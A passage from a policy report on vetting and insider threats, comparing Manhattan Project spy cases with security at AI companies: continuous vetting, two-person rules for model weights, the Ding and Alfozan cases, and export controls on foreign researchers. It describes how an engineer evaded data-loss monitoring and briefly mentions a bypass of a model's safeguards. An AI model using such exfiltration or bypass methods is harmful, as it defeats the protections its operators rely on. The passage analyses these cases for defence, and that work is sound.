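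British officials had an even clearer warning about Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist at Cambridge. In May 1943 MI5 recorded a "definite risk" that he would pass whatever he learned to the communists. His employers had promised to keep him away from the most secret work, but by June one of them admitted that Broda was much closer to it, because most of the staff working on less secret problems had left for Canada. They let him stay but decided not to send him overseas. Nobody ever charged Broda, but Brown counts him as a spy, and an MI5 officer who followed his circle suspected the same by November 1945.

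#### Oscar Seborer after the war

Seborer's later career shows how useful vetting can be at its best, but also how little it can prove. Klehr and Haynes (2019) pieced the story together from FBI files in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. The Army assigned him to the Manhattan Project because he had studied engineering, and security officials do not seem to have bothered him until after the war.

In 1948 he joined a Navy laboratory that worked on sonar. A year later its commander recommended removing him as a security risk. A review board overturned the recommendation and asked for more investigation, and in April 1950 the laboratory decided that he could stay. He then moved to another Navy office, where an officer who knew him reported him again. He was the only person in the unit without a clearance, and in June 1951 he resigned. The next month he and his brother Stuart sailed for Europe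 and ended up in the Soviet bloc.

None of these reviews found any sign of espionage, but they did limit what Seborer, who was in fact a spy, could see. The FBI first heard of his spying in the mid-1950s, from an informant inside the American Communist Party. In 1949, an Army general dropped a case against Stuart Seborer because the accusations were anonymous and people who knew him vouched for him. These are good reasons to drop a case, and most people who benefit from them are innocent, but Klehr and Haynes conclude that Stuart probably belonged to the same spy ring.

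### Britain's answer: positive vetting

Before 1950, British vetting relied mainly on checking names against MI5's records, so it could find only what someone had already reported. An official usually passed if the check found nothing damaging.

On 5 April 1950, five weeks after the trial of Klaus Fuchs, Attlee's government set up a committee on positive vetting, which meant actively investigating whether a person was reliable. The vetting would at first cover about 1,000 posts in which a disloyal person could do exceptional damage. Ministers accepted the plan on 13 November. They also wanted to convince the United States that Britain now took security seriously, since the Fuchs case had badly damaged atomic cooperation between the two countries.

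In autumn 1950, while the committee was at work, Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist at Harwell, disappeared with his family and turned out to have gone to the Soviet Union. The FBI had found communist books and pamphlets in his house in Oklahoma in 1942 and told a British liaison office, but MI5 did not receive the information until July 1950, apparently because of clerical errors. By then Pontecorvo had admitted to having communist relatives and was due to move to a university post, so MI5 took no further action.

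It isn't certain that Pontecorvo ever spied. He later said he left partly because of pressure from security officials. If that is true, the new strictness helped drive a leading physicist and everything he knew to the Soviet Union. In any case, moving him to Liverpool would have ended only his access to new secrets.

Fuchs's espionage also harmed people who had done nothing wrong. MI5 tapped the telephone of Herbert Skinner, Fuchs's superior at Harwell, and pressed him to cancel a trip to New York to see his wife's sick father. It kept a file on the couple until at least 1953. Harwell moved some members of Fuchs's old division to administrative jobs, and others left for good. The wife of one employee remembered that anyone who had once read a communist newspaper seemed to be under suspicion for life.

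Positive vetting probably would have revealed Fuchs's politics, because it included questioning people who knew the candidate. But Geoffrey Prime, a linguist at GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, passed it more than once while he was selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The authorities discovered his spying only because the police arrested him in 1982 for attacks on children and his wife then told them about it.

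### Two holders of Q clearances

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist from Argentina who had become an American citizen, worked on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos from 1979 to 1988 with a Q clearance. After losing the job, he spent years trying to persuade Congress to back his ideas on laser fusion. In 2008 he began talking to an undercover FBI employee he took for a Venezuelan official, and told him he could help Venezuela build a nuclear bomb within ten years. That November Mascheroni delivered a 132-page document containing Restricted Data. He pleaded guilty in 2013, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

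He was investigated for his clearance about thirty years before this crime. He had no grudge against the laboratory then, because he had not yet worked there. By the time of the crime, he had been without a clearance for two decades, so no later check on clearance holders would have covered him. He was also working largely from memory, which no laboratory can take back.

Jonathan Toebbe is a harder case for defenders of the system because he held active Q and Top Secret clearances when he turned to espionage. In April 2020 Toebbe, an engineer in the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, mailed a sample of secret documents on submarine reactors to a foreign government and offered to sell more. He said he had collected the material over several years and carried it past security checkpoints a few pages at a time.

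That government gave his letter to the FBI in December 2020. Until then, nobody in the United States seems to have known about the offer, which he had made more than eight months earlier. FBI agents posed as the buyer, paid him $100,000 in cryptocurrency and collected a memory card that he had hidden in a peanut butter sandwich. They arrested him and his wife Diana, who had acted as lookout, in October 2021. He received a prison sentence of a little over 19 years.

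Toebbe might still be at work if he had chosen a government that wanted his documents. His case shows that someone with active clearances at the highest level can remove documents for years without being stopped. It doesn't show that his original background investigation was careless, because nothing public suggests he intended to sell secrets when the Navy first cleared him.

### How much time the spies saved the Soviet Union

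The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Gibbs's *British and American counter-intelligence and the atom spies, 1941-1950* estimates that the spies together brought that date forward by at least a year. In 1951 the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy estimated the gain at 18 months or more. Estimates for Fuchs alone are usually between one and two years.

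All of these estimates compare what happened with a hypothetical Soviet programme without spies, so none can be exact. In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter and more powerful than the copied one. This suggests that without the stolen design, Soviet scientists could have built a bomb about two years later than they did, perhaps a little sooner if they had not spent time copying. But working on the copy had also taught them a good deal.

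The stolen information was less useful than it might have been because Soviet leaders did not trust it. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the early reports were a trick to lure his country into a costly dead end. Soviet scientists therefore had to check much of the information themselves. They still had to find uranium and build the plants.

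The gain is difficult to divide between the spies. Hall and Fuchs both reported on the plutonium bomb, so each man's reports could have confirmed the other's, and catching only one might have delayed the Soviet bomb by less than the estimate for him suggests. Nobody knows what Seborer contributed. Soviet authorities gave him a medal in 1964, and a party associate claimed that he had handed over the formula for the bomb, but a 1947 Soviet message described his group as hardly used. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) concludes from the laboratory's documents that he was not the most damaging of the four spies there.

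Stealing AI training methods is fairly similar to stealing atomic secrets, since a rival would still have to test the methods and train a model. But a thief who stole model weights could check the same day whether they were genuine, so neither suspicion like Beria's nor years of construction would delay their use.

### What the record cannot show

The known spies are not a fair sample of all spies. Venona analysts read about 3,000 messages, only part of the Soviet traffic, and a spy who appeared in none of them might never have been noticed. Seborer does not appear in the deciphered cables, and the public learned of him only 74 years after the war, when he was already dead. The record may also include a spy who never existed. In the early 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers described an agent at Los Alamos called Perseus. Klehr and Haynes think he was invented to protect Theodore Hall,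 who was still alive.

The sample is also biased towards one motive. The wartime spies whom Venona and Gouzenko exposed were working for the Soviet Union, which recruited heavily among communists. These cases alone cannot show whether investigators should look for political sympathies, because the same wartime project employed many communist sympathisers who, as far as anyone knows, gave nothing away. Without knowing how many sympathisers there were, nobody can calculate what share of them were spies.

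Four of the few thousand people who worked at Los Alamos during the war are known to have been spies. That is roughly one in a thousand, the rate the National Research Council assumed in its polygraph example, so the assumption looks reasonable for a top target in wartime. Any undiscovered spies would make the true rate at Los Alamos higher, and the rate at an ordinary laboratory was probably much lower.

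There is also no count of the people whom vetting deterred. Seborer may have been one. Soviet intelligence wanted him back at Los Alamos in 1947, and in May he applied for a civilian job there, but he withdrew the application a month later. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had by then made an FBI investigation a condition of such work, and a man with his family background might well have preferred to avoid one. The files do not include his reason, so this is a guess. If it is right, the new system kept a spy out of Los Alamos a few months after it began.

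Vetting also led Harwell to dismiss three junior researchers in 1948 because of communist connections. The dismissals may have prevented one of them from spying or deprived Britain of three loyal scientists.

### Failures that an AI company could repeat

#### A warning discounted

British officials knew enough about Fuchs and Broda to worry, but kept both because the project needed them. Peierls and Chadwick were honest men, yet they vouched for spies. An AI company is under similar pressure when it wants to hire one of the few people who can solve a problem holding up its next model. The manager who needs that person is badly placed to judge the risk, and so are colleagues who like them.

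Companies will sometimes be right to take the risk, as Groves apparently was with Oppenheimer. They can at least record the warning, the reason for overriding it and a date for someone else to review the decision. The reasons for clearing Fuchs in 1941 had largely disappeared by 1946, when the war was over and the Soviet Union was becoming an adversary. A review of those reasons might have led officials to move him to open research, even without proof that he had spied.

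#### A check delegated

AI companies depend on many people they don't employ, including contractors, cloud computing staff and researchers at partner firms. They also take on entire staffs when they acquire smaller companies. In each case, it is tempting to accept the other employer's word about these people, as Groves did. DOE does the same when it relies on another agency's investigation.

Relying on other organizations' checks saves money and can be safe if the company receives the findings as well as the result. MI5's concerns about Fuchs might have meant more to Groves in 1943 than they did to the officials in London, who had already decided they needed him. Privacy or employment law may prevent private employers from passing on such findings. A company that receives only a "yes" should repeat the check for anyone who can copy model weights. Information can also get lost on the way,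 as it did with Pontecorvo, so somebody has to confirm that it arrived.

#### A motive formed after access

Clearing someone who later decides to spy is the failure most likely to recur, because investigators cannot find an intention that doesn't exist yet when the person is hired. Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos and had no contact with Soviet intelligence until the following autumn. Mascheroni's grievance grew after he lost his job, and Toebbe seems to have turned against his employer, or decided he wanted money, while he held his clearances.

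AI companies also hire many people in their twenties to work on systems whose purpose may change. Someone who joined to do medical research might find two years later that the company is selling the model to an army, or might come to believe that no single company should control it. Most such people resign or protest, which is their right. Someone who instead decides to release the weights would have passed any honest investigation when hired, so the company would have to depend on later checks and on limits to what one person can take.

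Former staff are a smaller worry in AI than in nuclear weapons. Mascheroni's knowledge of bombs was still sensitive enough to prompt an FBI operation twenty years after he left Los Alamos. An AI researcher's knowledge of training methods might be out of date within two or three years, so restrictions on former AI staff could be much shorter.

#### A false history

Koval was born in Iowa and served in the Army under his own name, so a check of his documents would have found nothing wrong. He concealed that he had moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932 and studied in Moscow, and that the GRU had sent him back in 1940. An investigator would have had to ask where he had spent those eight years and then find somebody who remembered him there.

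A light identity check on everyone, including contractors, would stop most people who use stolen names, like the North Korean remote workers. Spies like Koval are much rarer and harder to catch, and looking for them makes sense only for the few posts that a foreign intelligence service would spend years trying to fill. For those posts, the company should be able to confirm with someone other than the applicant what the applicant did in each year of adult life.

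## Watching cleared people and limiting what each can take

A background investigation covers a person's life up to the day officials grant the clearance. To catch someone who offers secrets for sale years later, as Jonathan Toebbe did, an employer has to keep checking on cleared people while they work and make sure that none of them can take much alone.

### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

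For decades the government reinvestigated clearance holders at fixed intervals, usually every five years for Q or Top Secret and every ten for L or Secret. Between investigations, it relied largely on them to report their own problems. Aaron Alexis received a Secret clearance in 2008 as a Navy sailor. Police arrested him in 2010 for firing a gun through his ceiling, but he kept the clearance. In September 2013, by then a contractor, he used a valid pass to enter the Washington Navy Yard and killed twelve people.

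A reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which began in 2018, replaces the fixed intervals with continuous vetting. Computers regularly compare the names of clearance holders with several kinds of record:

- criminal and terrorism records
- credit reports and reports of suspicious financial transactions
- records of foreign travel
- public records, such as bankruptcies and court judgments.

A match produces an alert. An analyst confirms that the alert concerns the right person and that officials did not already know the information. If the matter is serious, an investigator follows up and an adjudicator applies the usual guidelines.

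A directive that took effect in 2017 also requires all clearance holders to report their own private foreign travel in advance, close and continuing contact with foreigners, and any attempt to blackmail them or get secrets out of them. Holders of Q and Top Secret clearances must also report foreign bank accounts, foreign business interests, new flatmates from abroad and windfalls of $10,000 or more. Clearance holders are also expected to report worrying behaviour by colleagues, such as unexplained wealth or a habit of ignoring security rules.

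Continuous vetting would probably have produced an alert about Alexis's arrest within days. It is much weaker against someone whose life looks normal. Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, posted secret documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The Defense Department had by then enrolled its clearance holders in continuous vetting, but the databases don't show what an employee reads at work. The Air Force's inspector general found that Teixeira's supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need, and that some of them had failed to report all they had seen.

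GAO has criticised the reform mainly for poor planning and measurement. In 2017 it found that the Director of National Intelligence had no plan for measuring whether automated checks worked. It added the clearance process to its list of high-risk government programmes in January 2018. In 2023 it reported that the Defense Department lacked a reliable schedule or cost estimate for the reform's main computer system, which the department had originally meant to finish in 2019. The government can therefore count the people it has enrolled much more easily than the spies or leaks it has prevented.

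An AI company could buy a similar service for court and credit records. It could not search terrorism files, border records or banks' reports of suspicious transactions, which are the sources most likely to show a hidden foreign tie.

### The Human Reliability Program

DOE applies stricter checks to people who could cause a disaster in a single shift. Its Human Reliability Program, set out in 10 CFR Part 712, dates from 2004 and merged two older programs. It covers people who work with, guard or transport nuclear explosives or the largest and most usable quantities of special nuclear material. It also covers some people who know the weak points in how these are protected. DOE can add other positions that would allow someone to do unacceptable damage.

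Everyone in the programme needs a Q clearance and must pass the same set of reviews every year:

- The supervisor reports on the person's behaviour and reliability at work.
- A doctor and a psychologist assess physical and mental fitness. The psychologist interviews the person each year and repeats a written test every third year.
- DOE security staff review the personnel security file.
- A manager considers all the results together before an official renews the certification.

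Participants also take at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year. Anyone with a blood alcohol level of 0.02% or more, a quarter of the usual American limit for driving, must go home and may not do the sensitive work for 24 hours. People who handle nuclear explosives may not drink in the eight hours before a shift.

A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone has become unreliable must remove that person from the sensitive duties at once and give the reasons in writing within 24 hours. The removal is a precaution, and under the rule it isn't in itself a reason to cut the person's pay. The person may return after a review, or can challenge a permanent removal at a hearing.

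Little public evidence shows whether the programme works. In 2010 DOE's inspector general examined the federal agents who drive nuclear weapons around the country, all of whom need certification. It found 16 alcohol-related incidents from 2007 to 2009 among nearly 600 agents, including two during missions while agents had stopped for the night. Certification did not prevent every incident, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the tests.

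A case from biological research gives some support to the medical reviews. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and some scientists doubt the evidence. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that his medical records contained enough to disqualify him from his clearance, but nobody responsible for the clearance had studied the records.

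For AI staff, temporary removal on full pay is the most useful part of the programme. A manager who can move a worried or angry weight custodian to other work for a week, without accusing him of anything, will act sooner than one who can only dismiss him. Random drug tests are harder to justify because they mainly prevent accidents with dangerous material and give an employer little information about theft.

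### Two-person rules

DOE and the armed forces require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon. Each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who cannot tell maintenance from sabotage does not count as one of the two.

The National Security Agency announced a similar rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied a huge number of its files. The rule barred administrators from moving certain data without another administrator's approval. It also suits model weights, since a computer can be programmed to release a file only after two people have entered their keys.

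We can estimate the benefit for the 150 people in the earlier example who can move a company's weights. Suppose one employee in a thousand would steal them, and vetting has removed none of these people. The chance of at least one thief in the group is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14%. The chance of at least two is about 1%, and the thieves would still have to find each other and arrange to work together.

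This calculation assumes that people turn to theft independently, but they often don't. Toebbe's wife acted as his lookout, and Klehr and Haynes think the Seborer brothers belonged to one ring. The second person may also approve requests without reading them, particularly a colleague who receives fifty a day. A company should therefore use the rule only for a few rare actions, such as copying weights off the protected network.

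### Oppenheimer's colloquium

Two-person rules protect files and objects better than ideas, which people can carry away in their heads. To protect ideas, Groves used compartmentalisation, which he later called "the very heart of security", and he wanted it inside Los Alamos too. Oppenheimer objected that in a laboratory inventing something new, nobody could tell in advance who would need which fact. The physicist Edward Condon, one of Oppenheimer's senior colleagues, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely because of the security rules.

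Oppenheimer and Groves reached a compromise that year. Oppenheimer could hold a regular colloquium where scientific staff discussed the problems of the whole laboratory, which Groves disliked but accepted. In return, Groves got a fenced site on a remote plateau, censored letters and restricted travel. Scientists at Los Alamos could exchange information with the project's other sites only through approved channels.

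Oppenheimer's approach sped up the work, though nobody can say by how much. In 1944 measurements showed that plutonium from a reactor would explode too early in the simple gun-type bomb the laboratory had planned. Within weeks he reorganised the laboratory around a much harder design, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium inwards. Staff could change jobs quickly because they already knew about each other's problems. David Hawkins, who wrote the official wartime history, thought the colloquium mattered more for the sense of common effort it gave the staff than for its information.

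The Soviet Union gained too, because Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were among the scientists at Los Alamos. Stricter separation would have hidden some things from Fuchs, but he worked on the plutonium bomb, so he would still have known its design. David Greenglass, a machinist with a narrow job, passed on sketches of the explosive parts he helped to make. Compartments limit what each spy can give away, but they help least against experts whose work is central to the project.

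The compromise only partly suits an AI company. People at Los Alamos discussed their work openly, but they did so behind a fence and could not easily leave or telephone a friend. A company that lets thousands of staff read the same research channels from home allows the open discussion Oppenheimer wanted but lacks the isolation Groves got in return.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them, according to the Department of Justice.

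Between May 2022 and April 2023, the Google engineer copied more than two thousand pages to a personal account, according to the trial evidence summarised in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The list of stolen secrets does not include model weights, so a rival would have learned how to build the supercomputer but would still have had to train its own model.

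Google had guards, cameras, restricted floors and software that monitored certain data transfers. Ding got around the software by pasting text from source files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*.

Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer in 2022, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told Google about neither, according to prosecutors' evidence reported in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

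Google first questioned the engineer about eighteen months after his first upload. According to the March 2024 indictment, it did so in December 2023, after noticing another upload. He said he had only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, Google's cameras showed a colleague scanning his badge on three days in December when he was in China.

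In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

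#### What would have stopped him

An investigation in 2019 would not have found the thefts, which began three years later. Ding, a Chinese citizen, could not have held an ordinary clearance, but excluding every foreign citizen is a very broad measure for stopping one thief.

Continuous vetting might have done better. A duty to report foreign travel and outside jobs would have forced him to either disclose the start-ups or risk losing access for breaking the rule. Border records would have shown that he was in China on days when his badge was scanned in California. A private employer cannot see border records, but it can compare badge scans with camera footage or laptop locations.

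Better control of what left Google's network would have helped most in Ding's case. Narrower access would have helped less, because his job required at least some of what he took. Google's monitoring missed text that he had moved into another application and saved in a new format. Blocking all uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have stopped this method without anyone having to judge his loyalty.

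### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and American permanent resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He denies the charge against him, and the case is still open.

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company determined that someone had installed it on about 28 September, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder was the size of a thumb, wrapped in toilet paper, and based on a part that costs $24. The room had no camera at the time, and OpenAI then installed one. It allegedly filmed Alfozan, the man accused of planting the recorder, checking behind the television, according to the complaint as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know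 about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI...*.

The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have since made wider allegations against the engineer. In October they said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. In November they said that he had more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, including a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, and that he had repeatedly asked an internal AI tool about the company's meetings with Saudi officials. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat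 în secret ședințele companiei* reports the November allegations from the Financial Times, along with his lawyers' reply that he was an overcurious tinkerer with no worse purpose.

One of Alfozan's lawyers, William Pernik, had earlier called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that nobody had charged his client with acting as a foreign agent. Prosecutors said in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or theft of trade secrets, but days later one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer.

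On 24 November a magistrate judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* adds that the defence plans to ask for a delay to the trial. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that the trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 before Judge Chhabria, who also tried Ding.

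#### If the allegations are true

A clearance investigator would have found Alfozan's Saudi connections easily, because he did not hide them. He was publicly listed as a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh and had talked on a podcast about returning home one day. Such ties are common among loyal immigrants, and a company that does business in Saudi Arabia may value them. If Alfozan had obeyed a reporting rule, a security officer would at least have learned about the job offers.

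He already had no permission to enter the room, so narrowing his access on paper would have changed nothing. A lock that opened only for authorised badges might have helped. A ban on personal electronics, as in government secure rooms, combined with frequent searches for hidden devices, might also have helped. The search on 30 September found the recorder two days after it was allegedly installed, but prosecutors say he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks that month.

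The internal AI tool is the part of the case with no nuclear precedent. An engineer working on a consumer product could apparently ask it about executives' meetings with a foreign ministry and get answers. A company can limit such a tool to information the person asking is already allowed to see, and can have it alert security staff when someone keeps asking about matters well outside their job.

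### Who could read the code at OpenAI

Several former employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that the company kept most of its code in a single shared store. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Slack, a chat service. The store's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

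OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate stores with strict controls. It said the shared store contains neither the model weights nor critical details of its models. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. According to one of the sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

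Both accounts could be accurate, because the former staff do not claim that everyone could copy the weights, and the company does not deny that many people could read a lot of code. No outsider has tested how much of a training method a patient reader could reconstruct from the shared store, which is what matters for vetting. Three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI came close to testing this in July 2026, when they broke into employees' accounts and reached the store. Clearing every employee would not have stopped them, but smaller stores would have limited what they found.

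### What watching costs

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Separating teams slows engineers who fix each other's code, and it may deter researchers used to the openness of universities. It burdens people every day who would never steal anything. But putting off security work also slows a company, since moving a quarter of the production engineers to security must have delayed products.

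How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends on what the employer watches. An employer that logs who opens the weights learns almost nothing about anyone's private life. Credit checks reveal more, and the medical reviews in the Human Reliability Program reveal a great deal. Those reviews can also backfire, because someone who fears removal may avoid seeing a doctor about depression. Even government agencies, which may look at an applicant's public social media posts, may not ask for passwords.

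False alarms are unavoidable because malicious insiders are so rare. If monitoring flags 1% of a company's 3,000 staff each month, it flags 30 people, nearly all of them loyal. A security officer can ask each of them for an explanation in a few days. If the company suspended them instead, it would temporarily lose up to 360 people a year and teach the rest to fear the security team. The officer also has to check each explanation against the files, because it may be false, as Ding's was.

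Monitoring data and access should therefore come first, with the same rules for everyone. Checks on finances and foreign contacts make sense for people who can move the weights or know a whole training method. Medical reviews would be hard to defend for anyone except the few custodians who could cause serious harm in a single shift.

The people who run the monitoring need watching too. They can read almost everything, and a manager might ask them to find out which employee spoke to a regulator. The company can apply the two-person rule to them too, so that nobody searches a colleague's messages without a written reason and approval from someone outside that colleague's chain of command.

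## Deciding about foreign and foreign-born researchers

Monitoring and two-person rules apply equally to everyone who has been cleared, but citizenship rules exclude people before anyone has investigated them. Such a rule would have kept some of the wartime bomb project's leading scientists out of it. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen in December 1942, when he ran the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. American law had classed him as an enemy alien until that October.

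About two dozen scientists later came to Los Alamos with the British team. They included Joseph Rotblat, a Polish citizen, and Klaus Fuchs, who had become a British citizen in 1942. The citizenship rule for an ordinary Q clearance would have kept out both Fermi and Fuchs.

A Q clearance requires U.S. citizenship, but the holder can be born abroad. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, came from Germany and became an American citizen in 1941, so he would meet this requirement. An AI company that copied the rule would need to know how many of its researchers are foreign citizens, but most published figures don't measure citizenship.

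### How many AI researchers come from abroad

The most quoted figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. According to Khawam and Schnabel, it puts the share of leading AI researchers in the United States who were foreign-born or foreign-educated at about 70% as of July 2023. This includes Americans who took a degree in London and people who left India as babies and went to school in Ohio.

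No good figure exists for the share of AI researchers who are foreign-born. In National Science Foundation surveys, more than half of the computer scientists and mathematicians with doctorates working in the United States were born abroad. Many of them have since become citizens.

MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, looked at researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, about 63% had earned their first degree outside the United States.

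In the same group, 38% had a first degree from China, slightly more than had one from the United States. Khawam and Schnabel give 38% for authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other conferences, without limiting it to people who work in the United States, so the year and group behind the figure are somewhat uncertain.

None of these measures shows how many researchers are foreign persons, the legal term for people who are not citizens, permanent residents or protected persons such as refugees. AI companies don't publish that number, so outsiders know only that it must be lower than the number born abroad.

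### Deemed exports and technology control plans

American law already restricts what some foreign employees may see at private companies. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology with military uses, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The company needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology there. Published information and most fundamental research are exempt.

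The difficulty for a company that trains AI models is knowing which technology is controlled. A January 2025 rule put the weights of some advanced models under export control, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. According to Khawam and Schnabel, a model's answers also count as controlled technology in some cases.

Companies in other industries manage these risks with a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. A chip manufacturer, for example, might list its controlled processes, check which employees need a licence to see each one, and keep anyone without a required licence out of the relevant folders and rooms. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also expects the plan to cover staff training, the commitment of senior managers and regular self-checks.

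Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to adopt these plans, with three depths of screening:

- Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and a search of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who query unreleased models or run tests for weapons and hacking abilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something close to a clearance, using the government's adjudicative guidelines.

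Some people would still need a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. They can approve the application on condition that the company follows its control plan. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until they decide. Exceptions let companies share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers China.

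#### Arms-export rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs, cover weapons and related technical data. Under the EAR, a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines their nationality, but the stricter ITAR rules count every citizenship the person has ever held. An engineer who left China and became a Canadian citizen is Canadian under the EAR, but under the ITAR, releasing technical data to her is an export to both countries. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

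Section 126.18 of ITAR is more flexible. It lets foreign companies that already have approval share data with their own employees of other nationalities. Nationality alone does not prohibit access under this section. The test is whether an employee has "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. An American AI company could ask its researchers about the same contacts, but it could not use the exemption, which applies to foreign companies.

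A company cannot always predict whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. Khawam and Schnabel propose keeping Chinese nationals out of work meant to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for everything else. That would exclude them from some safety tests but leave most research jobs open to them.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

In June 2026 the government briefly tried something much broader. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to block the use of that model's strong hacking abilities.

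On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

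The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick had cited the risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries using the models. The staff were not the government's main concern. Anthropic believed that officials had reacted to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's response to the problem.

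On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, and some trusted partners and their foreign staff, from the controls on Mythos 5, but not Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The foreign staff had been barred from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days, and no one had judged whether they were trustworthy.

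#### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick relied partly on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the department had apparently never used. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, describes several problems. BIS had advised in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked that power. The rule about military intelligence names particular countries, yet the order also covered Canadians and Britons. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court.

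The department withdrew the order after 18 days, so these questions may go unanswered. They are also mostly about customers. Giving a foreign employee the weights or source code is much closer to an ordinary deemed export than letting a customer type questions into a website.

#### What the order tested

The order was a crude way to stop hostile intelligence services. It shut out a loyal French engineer but placed no limit on an American who wanted to sell what the model found. It also caused Anthropic to lose its American customers, although it did not cover them. Defenders can answer that officials faced an urgent threat and used the only tool that worked within hours.

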